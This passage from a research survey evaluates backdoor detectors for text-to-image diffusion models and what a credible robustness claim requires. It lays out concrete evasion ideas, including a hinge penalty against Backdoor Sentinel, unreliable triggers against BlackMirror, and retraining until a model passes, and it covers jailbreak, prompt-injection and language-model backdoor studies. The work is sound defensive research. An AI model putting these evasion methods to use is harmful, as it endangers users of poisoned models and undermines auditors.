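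The choice of clean prompts may explain some of these disagreements. In the DAA paper, each clean prompt is a triggered prompt with the trigger removed, so the two groups describe similar scenes. For the EvilEdit test, Li and colleagues compared prompts about a "beautiful cat" with random COCO captions. A detector could do well on that test by distinguishing cats from other subjects, without recognizing the trigger. Clean prompts about cats would have been a better control. IBA raises a similar problem, because all its triggered prompts share a rare grammatical structure that ordinary captions lack.

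SET's scores also don't reliably lead to correct decisions. On IBA, its AUROC was 92.9%, but its accuracy was only 64.9%, compared with 50% for random guessing. On EvilEdit, its accuracy was 65.1%, lower than DAA-I's 73.1%. The sphere SET learned from clean prompts was evidently a poor boundary for these attacks.

The largest concern is how sharply the results depend on the settings. Li and colleagues varied the number of clean training prompts and left everything else the same:

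| Clean training prompts | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 37.8% | 54.9% |
| 800 | 61.8% | 63.7% |
| 1,000 | 95.1% | 84.8% |
| 1,200 | 44.5% | 62.1% |
| 1,500 | 70.1% | 74.7% |

They suggest that too few prompts describe normal behavior badly and that too many make the normal region too wide. That could explain a gradual rise and fall, but not a drop from 95% to 45% followed by a rise to 70%. Random variation between training runs is a more likely cause, so the 95% may come from a lucky run. Changing the denoising steps had a similar effect, with AUROCs between 14% and 68% for the alternatives. Repeating each setting several times would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

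This matters because the defender is assumed to have no triggered prompts, and so can't measure AUROC or discover that 1,000 training prompts work and 1,200 don't. The defender would have to trust that the published settings also suit a new model and an unknown attack.

IBA is stealthy, but it was designed to evade T2IShield, a year before SET existed. The introduction to *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* mentions adaptive settings, but its experiments include no attack designed to evade the scaling test. Such an attack could borrow IBA's approach and penalize differences in how clean and triggered prompts respond to scaling. It might fail, since it would have to match the responses in many layers and at several values of λ while still producing the target. Until someone tries it, SET's results on IBA show only that an attack designed to hide one attention signal can still be detected through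 another.

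## How have newer detectors been tested against attackers who know them?

A detector's score depends on how hard the attacker tried to avoid it. Papers on newer detectors contain three kinds of test:

1. The researchers run a published attack unchanged. For example, Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, tested a 2025 detector called NaviT2I on Rickrolling, an attack from 2022 that can't have been trying to hide from it.
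2. The researchers run a stealthier attack that nobody aimed at this detector. SET's test on IBA is an example, because IBA hides from T2IShield.
3. The researchers optimize an attack against the detector itself. The creators of a detector called Backdoor Sentinel did this by penalizing the signal it looks for while they trained a backdoor.

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests its detector on five attacks, two of them from 2026, but all five, including MasqLoRA, use their own published triggers and methods rather than ones adapted to evade the detector. Such a test shows that a detector works on more than the oldest backdoors, but it can't show how much an attacker would have to give up to avoid detection.

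### Comparing finished pictures

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that needs only the finished pictures. It adds unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man" to a prompt, generates several pictures and measures how similar they are. A clean prompt should give varied pictures, while a trigger with a fixed target should keep producing the same one. For noise-space backdoors, UFID adds a little random noise to the input instead of a phrase.

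In its creators' tests, UFID had an AUROC of 96% to 100% on noise-space attacks and 81% to 96% on text-trigger attacks. But its signal depends on the target, a weakness it shares with T2IShield. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the average similarity of the pictures that UFID compares. For VillanDiffusion, it was 0.94 with the trigger and 0.82 without it, but for BadT2I's swap of dogs for cats, it was 0.76 and 0.75.

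Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID works less well when the attacker's pictures are as varied as ordinary ones. Their adaptive attack exploits this weakness by training TrojDiff models whose trigger produces a mixture of the target and ordinary pictures. As the share of ordinary pictures rose, UFID detected the trigger less often, but the average MSE from the target also jumped above 0.15. They concluded that the attack had failed, since a picture that far from the target looks nothing like it.

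As with Elijah's repairs, an average error can't establish that. If ordinary pictures have an MSE of 0.30 from the target, a trigger that still produces a perfect copy half the time gives an average of 0.15. The attacker in this test was also weaker than real ones, because BadT2I already evades UFID without mixing in any ordinary pictures.

BlackMirror also examines only pictures, but it looks for a mismatch with the prompt. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model (one that accepts pictures and text) lists the objects in the picture. For example, a prompt for a dog with an umbrella might produce a cat with an umbrella under a tree. The cat and the tree are unexpected, and the dog is missing. BlackMirror removes the correctly drawn umbrella from the prompt and generates five new pictures. If the cat remains in all five but the tree disappears, a backdoor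 probably produced the cat. Separate questions cover patches and styles.

Over eight attacks, BlackMirror had an average F1 of 89%, compared with 72% for UFID. It caught 95% of the triggered prompts but flagged 15% of the clean ones. The paper says the false positive rate for object swaps is below 5%, but its results table lists 14% for BadT2I and 10% for EvilEdit. The paper also describes generating 200 prompts for each target, but the percentages fit tests of only 50. If so, the 14% for BadT2I would be 4 false alarms among 28 clean cases, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 33%.

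Li and colleagues report no adaptive attack on BlackMirror, but their results suggest two. An attacker could choose a target that resembles the original object. BlackMirror caught 91% of BadT2I's triggered prompts when the backdoor turned dogs into cats, but only 52% when it turned motorbikes into bikes. An attacker could also make the backdoor slightly unreliable. BlackMirror flags an object only if its average score over the five pictures exceeds 0.999, so one picture without the target is enough for the prompt to pass. If the backdoor failed 10% of the time, independently for each picture, it would escape about 41% of the checks, because all five pictures would show the target only 59% of the time.

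### Watching the network at work

NaviT2I looks inside the denoising network. It replaces one word of the prompt at a time with padding, skipping common words like "the", and measures how much the network's activations (the outputs of its internal units) change. For word k, it computes

V_k = δ(c, c_k)/‖E(c) − E(c_k)‖

where c is the full prompt, c_k is the prompt without word k, and δ adds up the average changes in the layers. E is the text encoder's output, so the division corrects for words that change the prompt's meaning more than others. The prompt's score is the largest V_k divided by the average of the values that remain after dropping roughly the top quarter.

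Suppose a prompt has six words with values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0. The last value belongs to the trigger. NaviT2I drops the two highest values and averages the other four, which gives 1.0. The highest value is three times that average, so the score is 3.0. Without an outlier, the score would be close to 1.

NaviT2I examines only the first denoising step because the prompt has the most influence early in generation. When Zhai and colleagues switched prompts partway through, the picture followed the early prompt even if the later one covered more steps. NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds to check a prompt, compared with 7.4 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID.

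The defender sets NaviT2I's threshold at 1.2 standard deviations above the average score of clean prompts. If those scores followed a bell curve, NaviT2I would flag about 12% of clean prompts. The BlackMirror paper reports measured rates between 4% and 18%.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, instead follow the predicted noise from step to step. Their detector measures

D_t = MSE(ε̂_t, ε̂_{t−1})

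where ε̂_t is the network's noise prediction at step t. With a clean prompt, the prediction changes smoothly. A trigger tends to cause a sudden jump as it pulls the picture toward the target. The detector learns the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of D_t from 500 clean prompts, and flags a new prompt if D_t exceeds μ_t + k_tσ_t at any step in the first 60% of the process. The multiplier k_t is 2.5 where clean prompts vary most and rises to 6 where they vary least, which limits false alarms from checking so many steps.

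This check requires a log of the predictions but not the model's weights, so an outside auditor could run it without the company handing over its model.

Two papers compared UFID and NaviT2I on similar attacks. Each cell shows the AUROC from the NaviT2I paper, followed by the one from the Backdoor Sentinel paper:

| Attack | UFID | NaviT2I | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 96–100% / 98% | 99–100% / 100% | not tested / 100% |
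| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 48% / 45% | 97% / 95% | not tested / 97% |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 62% / 60% | 90% / 86% | not tested / 96% |
| EvilEdit | 43% / 50% | 86% / 75% | not tested / 80% |
| Personalization | 64% / 71% | 99.8% / 66% | not tested / 81% |

NaviT2I's results on BadT2I held up well when another team tested it. The papers used different personalization backdoors, which may explain the large gap in the last row. The backdoor in the Backdoor Sentinel paper used DreamBooth and disturbed the predictions mostly in the middle and later steps, after the steps that NaviT2I checks. An attacker who knew how NaviT2I works could try to delay the disturbance in the same way.

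The EvilEdit scores in the Backdoor Sentinel paper need the same caution as SET's, because all the triggered prompts mentioned a "beautiful dog" and none of the clean ones mentioned a dog. The NaviT2I paper avoided this problem by using prompts about cats for both groups.

### Can a trigger hide from NaviT2I?

Zhai and colleagues considered several ways to evade their detector, NaviT2I, including spreading the trigger over several words so that no single word stands out. NaviT2I still had an AUROC of 99.9% on a two-word VillanDiffusion trigger and 90% on BadT2I's sentence trigger, "I like this photo." Both were existing attacks that had not been trained to evade NaviT2I, and both used a fixed string of words as the trigger.

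Another way is to use a style of writing as the trigger. Zhai and colleagues tried to train a BadT2I backdoor that responded to prompts written like the Bible. It worked only 28.5% of the time and also activated on 16.3% of ordinary prompts. They suggested that the denoising network might be unable to learn such subtle features of a text. However, IBA backdoors respond reliably to a sentence structure and SemBD backdoors to a meaning, which is evidence against this explanation. The failure of one style trigger is therefore weak evidence of what a more skilled attacker could do.

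*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* argues that NaviT2I relies on explicit trigger words and is much less effective when the trigger is a meaning. NaviT2I's formula shows how this could happen. For example, a six-word prompt might have four words that contribute to the trigger, with values of 2.8, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and two others with values of 1. NaviT2I drops the two highest values before averaging, but the two remaining trigger words raise the average to 1.9. The score falls to 1.6, even though the trigger words affect the network as strongly as in the earlier example.

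Zhai and colleagues also trained an attack with a penalty that keeps the changes in activation consistent, and they report that NaviT2I remains effective against it. This test comes closest to what an informed attacker would do, because the penalty acts on the signal NaviT2I uses for detection. But an attacker could combine such a penalty with a trigger that depends on the whole prompt, which would be harder to detect than either change alone.

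### Three attempts to evade Backdoor Sentinel

The creators of Backdoor Sentinel attacked their own detector in three ways. In the most direct one, they added a penalty to the backdoor's training objective:

L = L_backdoor + α Σ_t ‖ε̂_t − ε̂_{t−1}‖²

The penalty pushes the network to make nearly the same noise prediction at neighboring steps, which should remove the jumps the detector looks for. Wang and colleagues tried several values of the weight α and measured detection, ASR and FID. As α rose, the detector became less accurate, but the pictures also became much worse, with and without the trigger. They concluded that an attacker would have to ruin the model to avoid detection.

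This conclusion is too strong, because the penalty pushes D_t lower than the attacker needs. Suppose D_t averages 0.010 for clean prompts at some step, with a standard deviation of 0.002. With k_t = 2.5, the detector's limit is 0.015. If a triggered prompt scores 0.030, the attacker only has to get it below 0.015. The penalty instead keeps pushing D_t toward zero, far below its normal value for clean prompts. A working model has to change its predictions as the picture takes shape, so the penalty was bound to damage the model.

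A better-informed attacker would penalize only the excess on triggered prompts, for example with

α Σ_t max(0, D_t − μ_t − 2σ_t)

This penalty disappears once a triggered prompt looks normal, and it never affects clean prompts. The attacker could estimate μ_t and σ_t by running the model on clean prompts, just as the defender does. IBA's penalty on attention maps took a similar approach, and in the IBA paper's tests the model's images from clean prompts stayed close to normal quality.

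Wang and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the penalty but not its form. Their results show that one crude way to hide a backdoor has serious drawbacks for the attacker. An attacker could also start from a backdoor that is already hard to detect, such as EvilEdit. The detector's AUROC on EvilEdit was 80% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 65% on the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

The second attempt changes the guidance setting, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. At each step, the program makes one noise prediction with the prompt and one without it, and combines them:

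ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + w[ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

Here ∅ is an empty prompt and w is the guidance setting. A larger w exaggerates the prompt's effect. If the auditor learned the normal range of D_t at one value of w and a user chose another, the D_t values for both clean and triggered prompts could shift relative to that range.

The backdoor had an ASR of 100% at every value of w Wang and colleagues tried, so changing w didn't weaken the attack. They call this an adaptive attack, but it is closer to a check of whether the detector tolerates ordinary use. Nobody retrains the backdoor to hide it, and they note that users might change w by accident. The company running the model could also record w and recalculate the normal range. Good detection in this test would be useful to know about, but it wouldn't show that a backdoor can't evade the detector.

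In the third attempt, Wang and colleagues trained BadT2I backdoors only on the last 40% of the denoising steps, because the detector ignores them. The ASR was 0%. When they trained only on the earlier steps, the ASR was 100% and the detector classified 93% to 94% of prompts correctly.

This is the most convincing of the three tests because the attacker knew exactly which steps the detector did not check and still failed. Wang and colleagues explain that the late steps only adjust details, so they cannot change what the picture shows. A backdoor whose target is a detail, such as a faint texture, might still succeed there. The researchers also didn't try a backdoor that acts mainly in the late steps but starts slightly earlier, which might produce a smaller jump.

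Backdoor Sentinel also includes a repair method. After it flags a prompt, a language model writes 100 longer versions that keep the possible trigger, and a second image generator draws them correctly. Brief training on the suspicious steps then steers the backdoored model toward those pictures. Across four attacks, the average ASR fell from 85% to 1.5%, while the FID on clean prompts hardly changed. The repair needs a second model that doesn't respond to the trigger. Because it starts from a prompt the detector has flagged, an attack that evades the detector would also avoid the repair.

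### Rewriting every prompt

*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite every prompt, so it doesn't need to detect the trigger. The language model chooses words that differ in meaning but should produce a similar picture, and adds a few harmless details. "Latte", for example, might become "beige beverage". Ordinary synonyms are not enough, because a backdoor can also affect words with similar meanings. When the researchers replaced "beautiful cat" with "pretty neko" (*neko* is Japanese for cat), an EvilEdit model still drew a zebra.

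The table shows part of the results, with GPT-4o as the judge. The short prompts are like "a photo of a beautiful car", and the long ones use captions from COCO:

| Attack and trigger | Short, no defense | Short, PEPPER | Long, no defense | Long, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, look-alike letter | 94% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 100% | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
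| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100% | 21% | 5% | 5% |

PEPPER clearly stops some backdoors, but its low ASR on EvilEdit with long prompts doesn't show that it works there, because that attack already failed without a defense. PEPPER also did little against VillanDiffusion's "latte coffee" trigger.

Chew and colleagues compared the automatic judges with human judgments on 200 pictures and found about 99% agreement. All 200 came from PEPPER on long prompts, where the target rarely appeared, so a judge that nearly always answered "no" would also have agreed with people most of the time. On short prompts, the automatic judges sometimes disagreed sharply with each other. With UFID as the defense, the ASR for EvilEdit's "beautiful cat" trigger was 99% when measured with CLIP and 11% when measured with GPT-4o.

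Rewriting can also change what the user asked for. One trigger, "sks", is a meaningless string in this context but also the name of a rifle, and PEPPER turned "a photo of sks" into a description of sporting rifles on a workbench. For the Rickrolling models, the FID on long prompts rose from 23 to 32.

The PEPPER paper includes no adaptive attack, though it suggests that future work consider backdoors that work on long prompts. An attacker could train the backdoor on long captions, or on prompts that PEPPER has already rewritten, so that the trigger still works after rewriting. SemBD would be a natural first test because it is activated by the scene a prompt describes, which PEPPER is meant to keep when it changes the words.

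### Which defenses have faced an informed attacker?

The table lists the adaptive tests for each defense, including those by other teams. A question mark means the answer is uncertain. The Elijah and TERD papers may also include their own adaptive tests.

| Defense | Adaptive test | What the attacker knew | How the evasion varied | Result | Repeated by another team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah, TERD, PureDiffusion | TooBad's faint, sparse trigger | How trigger searches work | Two limits, alone and together | Reported detection of 0% with both limits | No |
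| PureDiffusion | Three targets, or a weak trigger | Its two detection tests | Each change separately | At least 97% of models caught | ? |
| Diff-Cleanse, textual perturbation | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| DisDet | Trigger trained to pass its test | The exact test | ? | 99.9% of triggered noise passed | Published attacks only |
| T2IShield | IBA | Its attention signal | With and without a penalty | 3% or less of triggered prompts caught, ASR 97.5% | Yes |
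| DAA | EvilEdit without the end marker | Which token it tracks | One version | ASR fell from 80% to 56%, AUROC by 3 to 5 points | Published attacks only |
| UFID | Target mixed with ordinary pictures | That it compares pictures | Several mixing ratios | Detection fell, average error rose | Published attacks only |
| NaviT2I | Bible-style trigger | That it masks single words | One style | ASR 28.5% | Published attacks only |
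| NaviT2I | Penalty on activation changes | Its signal | ? | Reported as still effective | Published attacks only |
| Backdoor Sentinel | Penalty on noise changes | Its signal | Several weights, one form | Detection and picture quality fell | ? |
| Backdoor Sentinel | Changed guidance | That users can change it | Several settings | ASR 100% | ? |
| Backdoor Sentinel | Training on unmonitored steps | Which steps it checks | Two ranges of steps | ASR 0% on the unmonitored steps | ? |
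| SET, BlackMirror, PEPPER | None reported | – | – | – | – |

"Published attacks only" means another team re-ran the defense, but only against existing attacks. Such tests can confirm or correct a detector's ordinary scores, as they did for UFID and NaviT2I, but they don't check its results against adaptive attacks.

The teams that built the defenses also designed most of these attacks, and they had little reason to look for the most damaging one. T2IShield is an exception, since some of its creators later developed IBA. The SemBD team re-ran IBA and confirmed that it evades T2IShield, although the attack worked less often than in the original test.

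## What would a credible robustness claim require?

The attacker's effort limits what an adaptive attack can reveal. In earlier work on image classifiers and language models, two teams broke 25 defenses between them, even though the creators of about half had already run adaptive tests. The creators' mistakes are easy to repeat with image generators, where each attack attempt can require a training run.

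### How adaptive tests go wrong

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier go wrong. All 13 defenses came from leading conferences, and nearly all had been tested with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues got past every one using existing techniques. The attacks in the original tests had often optimized the wrong objective.

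One defense used a separate detector for each class to reject altered pictures. Its creators tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although an attacker only has to fool the detector for the class that the classifier reports. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, the share of attacked pictures that the system handled correctly fell from 30% to 11%, at a fixed false positive rate of 5%. The main adaptive test of Backdoor Sentinel had a similar flaw, because its penalty pushed the detection signal much lower than an attacker needs.

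Another defense accepted a picture only if the classifier's answer survived random noise and a deliberate attack could quickly change that answer. Its creators tested it with an adaptive attack that combined four goals in one formula, which was hard to optimize. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a picture that the classifier confidently got wrong, then moved it back toward the original until it passed both checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the pictures.

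Randomness can also make a defense look stronger than it is. The defense ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. Its accuracy fell from 35% to 15% when the attack averaged over 40 random deletions at each step. The equivalent attack on defenses that rewrite prompts, such as PEPPER, would train the backdoor on many rewrites of each prompt.

These lessons apply to image generators, but backdoor attackers work under different constraints. Someone who makes adversarial examples changes one input to a fixed model and usually has to keep the change below an agreed size. A backdoor attacker changes the model itself, and there is no agreed limit on that change. A robustness claim therefore needs a definition of a working attack. For example, the claim could be that the detector caught at least 90% of triggered prompts for every attack that had an ASR above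 80% and raised FID by less than 3. Without such limits, evaluators could count an attack that ruins the generator as a successful evasion, or one that works half the time as a failure.

### Attackers who can see the score

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that the model reads. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

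In each attack, a program repeatedly proposes a prompt, runs it against the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to propose a better one. Against one defense, MetaSecAlign, these attacks succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for a fixed set of attacks. When the defense was a separate detector, the program also received the detector's confidence score. It got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

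Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded every time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because a program that optimizes against an automatic judge can find attacks that the judge wrongly scores as successful. An attack that optimized GPT-4o's answers about an image generator's output would need the same check.

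Searching for a backdoor is slower than searching for a prompt if each attempt requires training, but some backdoors can be made quickly. An EvilEdit edit takes about a second, and NaviT2I takes 1.2 seconds to check a prompt. An attacker could try 1,000 edits with different triggers, targets and layers, and check 20 prompts for each, in about seven hours. Generating pictures to see which edits work would take longer, but one person could still do the whole search.

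An attacker who can run the detector may be able to evade it simply by training many backdoored models and publishing one that passes. Suppose that a detector misses 5% of backdoored models, and that chance differences between training runs determine which ones it misses. An attacker who trains 20 models then has a 64% chance of getting at least one past the detector, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. With 59 models, the chance is 95%. Against this attacker, a 95% detection rate multiplies the average work per successful backdoor by about 20. If the misses come from randomness in the detector's own trigger search, the defender can reduce the attacker's advantage by running the search again.

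Defenders of image generators can scan a published model again next year with a better detector, because the model stays the same. Defenders in the language-model tests don't have this advantage. Scanning again doesn't help people who used the model in the meantime, though, and the attacker can always publish another.

### Training a backdoor more or less than usual

Sometimes an attacker can avoid detection without a new method. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, changed only how intensely the model learned the backdoor. Yan and colleagues presented the study at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. They used RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify sentiment and hate speech, and planted backdoors with three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure. They trained the backdoors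 in three ways:

| Training | Poison rate | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | ASR reaches 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | ASR reaches 70% |

Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of them. The detection rate of one detector, a random forest that examines statistics of the model's weights, fell from 100% to 0% on the hate-speech data. In a standard benchmark, all three detectors had caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models.

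The two other detectors search for the trigger by gradient descent, and Yan and colleagues examined one case to see why such searches fail. After conservative training, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search could find the right trigger and reject it as too weak. After aggressive training, the model responded only to the exact trigger, and the loss had almost no gradient at nearby patterns to guide the search.

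Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion also follow gradients to a trigger, so the same two problems could affect them. Their tests covered a range of poison rates, but the learning rate and length of training matter too. Conservative training may, however, suit image generators less well, because a generator that has only partly learned a backdoor may produce a blurry target, whereas a classifier either gives the target label or doesn't. VillanDiffusion failed altogether at poison rates below 5% in one test. Researchers could find out with little extra work by saving copies of a model at several points during backdoor training and running the detector on each copy that produces the target reliably.

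### How many models are enough?

Suppose that a detector catches all 20 backdoored models in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)²⁰. This chance is 5% when p is 13.9%, so at 95% confidence the detector could still miss about 14% of such models. In general, the highest miss rate compatible with n successes in a row is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Backdoored models, none missed | Miss rate could still be |
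|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

One miss among 20 models would raise the limit from 14% to about 22%. The formula also applies to false alarms on clean models.

The calculation assumes that the models are independent, but in many tests they are not. Suppose researchers choose ten triggers and train ten models with each, and that the correlation between results for the same trigger is 0.5. The 100 models then provide about as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18, independent ones. Similarly, 50,000 noise samples from a few backdoored models give a very precise detection rate for those models but provide little evidence about the next one.

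The limits also apply only to backdoors like those in the test, and an attacker doesn't pick a backdoor at random from the researchers' collection. A detector could succeed 299 times in a row and still always miss some other kind of trigger, so a large sample can't replace an adaptive attack.

### How rare triggers affect the alarms

If π is the share of prompts that carry a trigger, the share of alarms that are correct is

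π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose a website receives a million prompts, one in 10,000 carries a trigger, and the site's detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. The detector catches 95 of the 100 triggered prompts and wrongly flags 49,995 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 50,090 alarms, or about 0.2%, are real. For half the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.01%. Showing that an FPR is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean prompts without a false alarm.

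A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most triggered prompts at such a low FPR. Suppose a detector's scores for clean and triggered prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, and its AUROC is 95%, about SET's average in its creators' test. It would catch 75% of triggered prompts at an FPR of 5%, but only 22% at 0.1% and 8% at 0.01%. Evaluations of a detector meant for a busy website should therefore report its TPR at a very low FPR. Someone checking a single suspicious model by hand can tolerate more false alarms.

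### Fixing the threshold and testing clean models

Researchers have to choose a defense's detection threshold before they see the test results, because a real defender has no labeled triggers to tune it on. For example, a researcher who adjusted T2IShield's threshold after seeing IBA's prompts could report a good result that users of the published threshold would not get.

The same applies to every other choice, such as which layers and denoising steps to use. A detector that guesses at random on 20 clean and 20 backdoored models has only a 4% chance of getting at least 26 of the 40 right. If its creators try 20 settings whose results are independent and report the best one, the chance rises to 56%. They can avoid this by choosing all the settings on one collection of models, publishing the program, and then testing it on models that somebody else has made.

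Setting a threshold also takes many clean models. If the defender sets it just above the highest score among 20 clean models, the true FPR could still be as high as 14%, by the same formula used for missed backdoors.

The clean models should include fine-tuned ones, since many people download image generators that have been trained further on, for example, anime or product photographs. If the test compares backdoored models only with the original Stable Diffusion, a detector can score well just by detecting that the weights have changed. The weight-based detector in Yan and colleagues' study failed because aggressive training had moved the weights much further than in the models it was trained on. Harmless fine-tuning might also move the weights far enough to cause false alarms.

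A fairer test pairs every backdoored model with a clean one trained on the same pictures, for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate, but without the trigger. The test should also include harmless personalized models. For example, a user might fine-tune a model with DreamBooth so that the rare word in "sks dog" reliably produces their own dog. This differs from a backdoor only in that the user wanted it, and many detectors can't distinguish the two.

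### Which backdoors and settings to cover

A broad test varies the target type, trigger, poison rate and training intensity. Five target types, four triggers, three poison rates and three intensities make 180 combinations, which would take a lot of training to cover. But 20 well-chosen models can include every pair of settings at least once, such as a style target with a low poison rate. Training the set three times with new random starting points gives 60 models. If the defense misses none of them and the results are independent, the upper limit on the miss rate is 5%.

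Samplers are easier to cover because researchers can run the same model with several of them. They should use at least one random and one deterministic sampler, and confirm that the backdoor works with each before testing the defense. Otherwise, they may credit a defense with stopping BadDiffusion when the sampler had already stopped it.

The results should list the worst group as well as the average. A detector that catches every backdoor for four target types and half of those for the fifth averages 90% across the five types. An attacker who reads the paper will choose the fifth type and evade detection half the time.

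### Models with several text encoders

Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders: CLIP-L, the larger CLIP-G and the much larger T5-XXL. Other generators have two or four. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, applied the Rickrolling method to every possible subset of Stable Diffusion 3's encoders to find the smallest one an attacker needs. The trigger was a Cyrillic "o" in the prompt. The answer depended on the target:

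| What the trigger changes | Encoders the attacker must alter | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | All three | 98% |
| One object | CLIP-G | 100% |
| The style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 100% |
| An action, such as pointing | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% |

Altering only the two CLIP encoders gave an ASR of 70% for the whole picture. The attacker can instead leave the original weights alone and train small add-ons called low-rank adapters, which have at most 0.2% as many parameters as the encoders. This worked about as well, and FID stayed within about half a point of the clean model's. People often share adapters as separate files, so a test for backdoored adapters needs harmless ones too.

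Chen and colleagues also compared object-replacement attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL. On the larger model, EvilEdit's ASR fell from 100% to 46% and a personalization attack's ASR fell from 92% to 6%, while Rickrolling's barely changed, from 99% to 98%. They used only one target per attack type, and better settings might restore the weaker attacks. Anyone moving an old benchmark to a new model should still check the attacks first and replace any that no longer work.

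Defenses that examine text vectors can miss an attack that alters only some of the encoders. If the attacker changes only CLIP-G, a check of T5-XXL will find nothing wrong. A defender might instead compare the encoders, since the altered one now represents a cat while the other two still represent a dog. However, the outputs of clean encoders also conflict on some prompts. Chen and colleagues tested no detectors, so it is not yet known how well this would work.

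### What joint attention does to attention maps

Instead of using separate cross-attention layers, Stable Diffusion 3 puts the text tokens and the patches of the picture into one list, and everything in the list can attend to everything else:

softmax([Q_image; Q_text][K_image; K_text]ᵀ/√d)[V_image; V_text]

The semicolons mean that one set of vectors follows the other. A program can extract the part of the result that shows how much each patch attends to each text token, which resembles a set of cross-attention maps. But an old detector can't simply use these maps without changing its settings.

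Text tokens now share attention with the picture's patches. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 4,096 patches, and the prompt takes up 154 positions in the original design. If all the scores were equal, the text would receive only 3.6% of a patch's attention. If the text instead received 20% and the maps kept their old shapes, every map would be a fifth as strong as before, and a clean prompt whose F was 3.0 would have an F of 0.6. T2IShield flags anything below 2.5, so it would flag this prompt and probably almost all others.

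Rescaling the maps would fix that problem, but joint attention creates a deeper one. In the older models, the vector for "dog" stays the same in every cross-attention layer. With joint attention, each layer mixes the text vectors with one another and with the picture, so after several layers the position that began as "dog" may also carry information about the beach. Its map would then no longer show the influence of one word. Clean prompts might produce similar maps for all their words, and a trigger might spread its effect through the other words without making their maps look unusual.

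Using several text encoders further complicates detection. CLIP and T5 each give "dog" a separate position, so a detector needs a rule for combining two maps. DAA tracks CLIP's end marker, but T5's end marker was not trained to summarize the prompt. The two CLIP encoders also supply a summary vector that adjusts every layer directly, so some of a trigger's effect can reach the image without passing through attention.

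SET would need retesting too, because scaling the joint attention scores also changes how parts of the picture attend to one another. Attention might still reveal a backdoor in these models, but results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 are not evidence either way.

Noise-space defenses may not transfer directly to Stable Diffusion 3, which mixes a picture x_0 with noise ε as x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε, with t running from 0 to 1, and trains the network to predict ε − x_0. If an attacker replaced x_0 with the target y and ε with ε + δ, where δ is the trigger, the network would learn to predict ε + δ − y. At t = 1, its average output on triggered noise would be δ − y, which depends on the unknown target. Elijah's search assumes that this average is a fixed fraction of the trigger, so its objective would be wrong here. TERD compares two noise samples, so both δ and y would cancel, and its main idea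 might carry over more easily.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better testing can't remove every limit on a robustness claim. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors in classifiers can't be detected by any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

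Their most general result concerns a defender who can only send inputs to a classifier and see its outputs. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. To activate the backdoor, the attacker slightly changes an input so that it contains a valid signature. In their example, a loan applicant changes the last digits of the requested amount and the bank's classifier approves the loan. If the signature scheme is secure, no one without the key can efficiently find any input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

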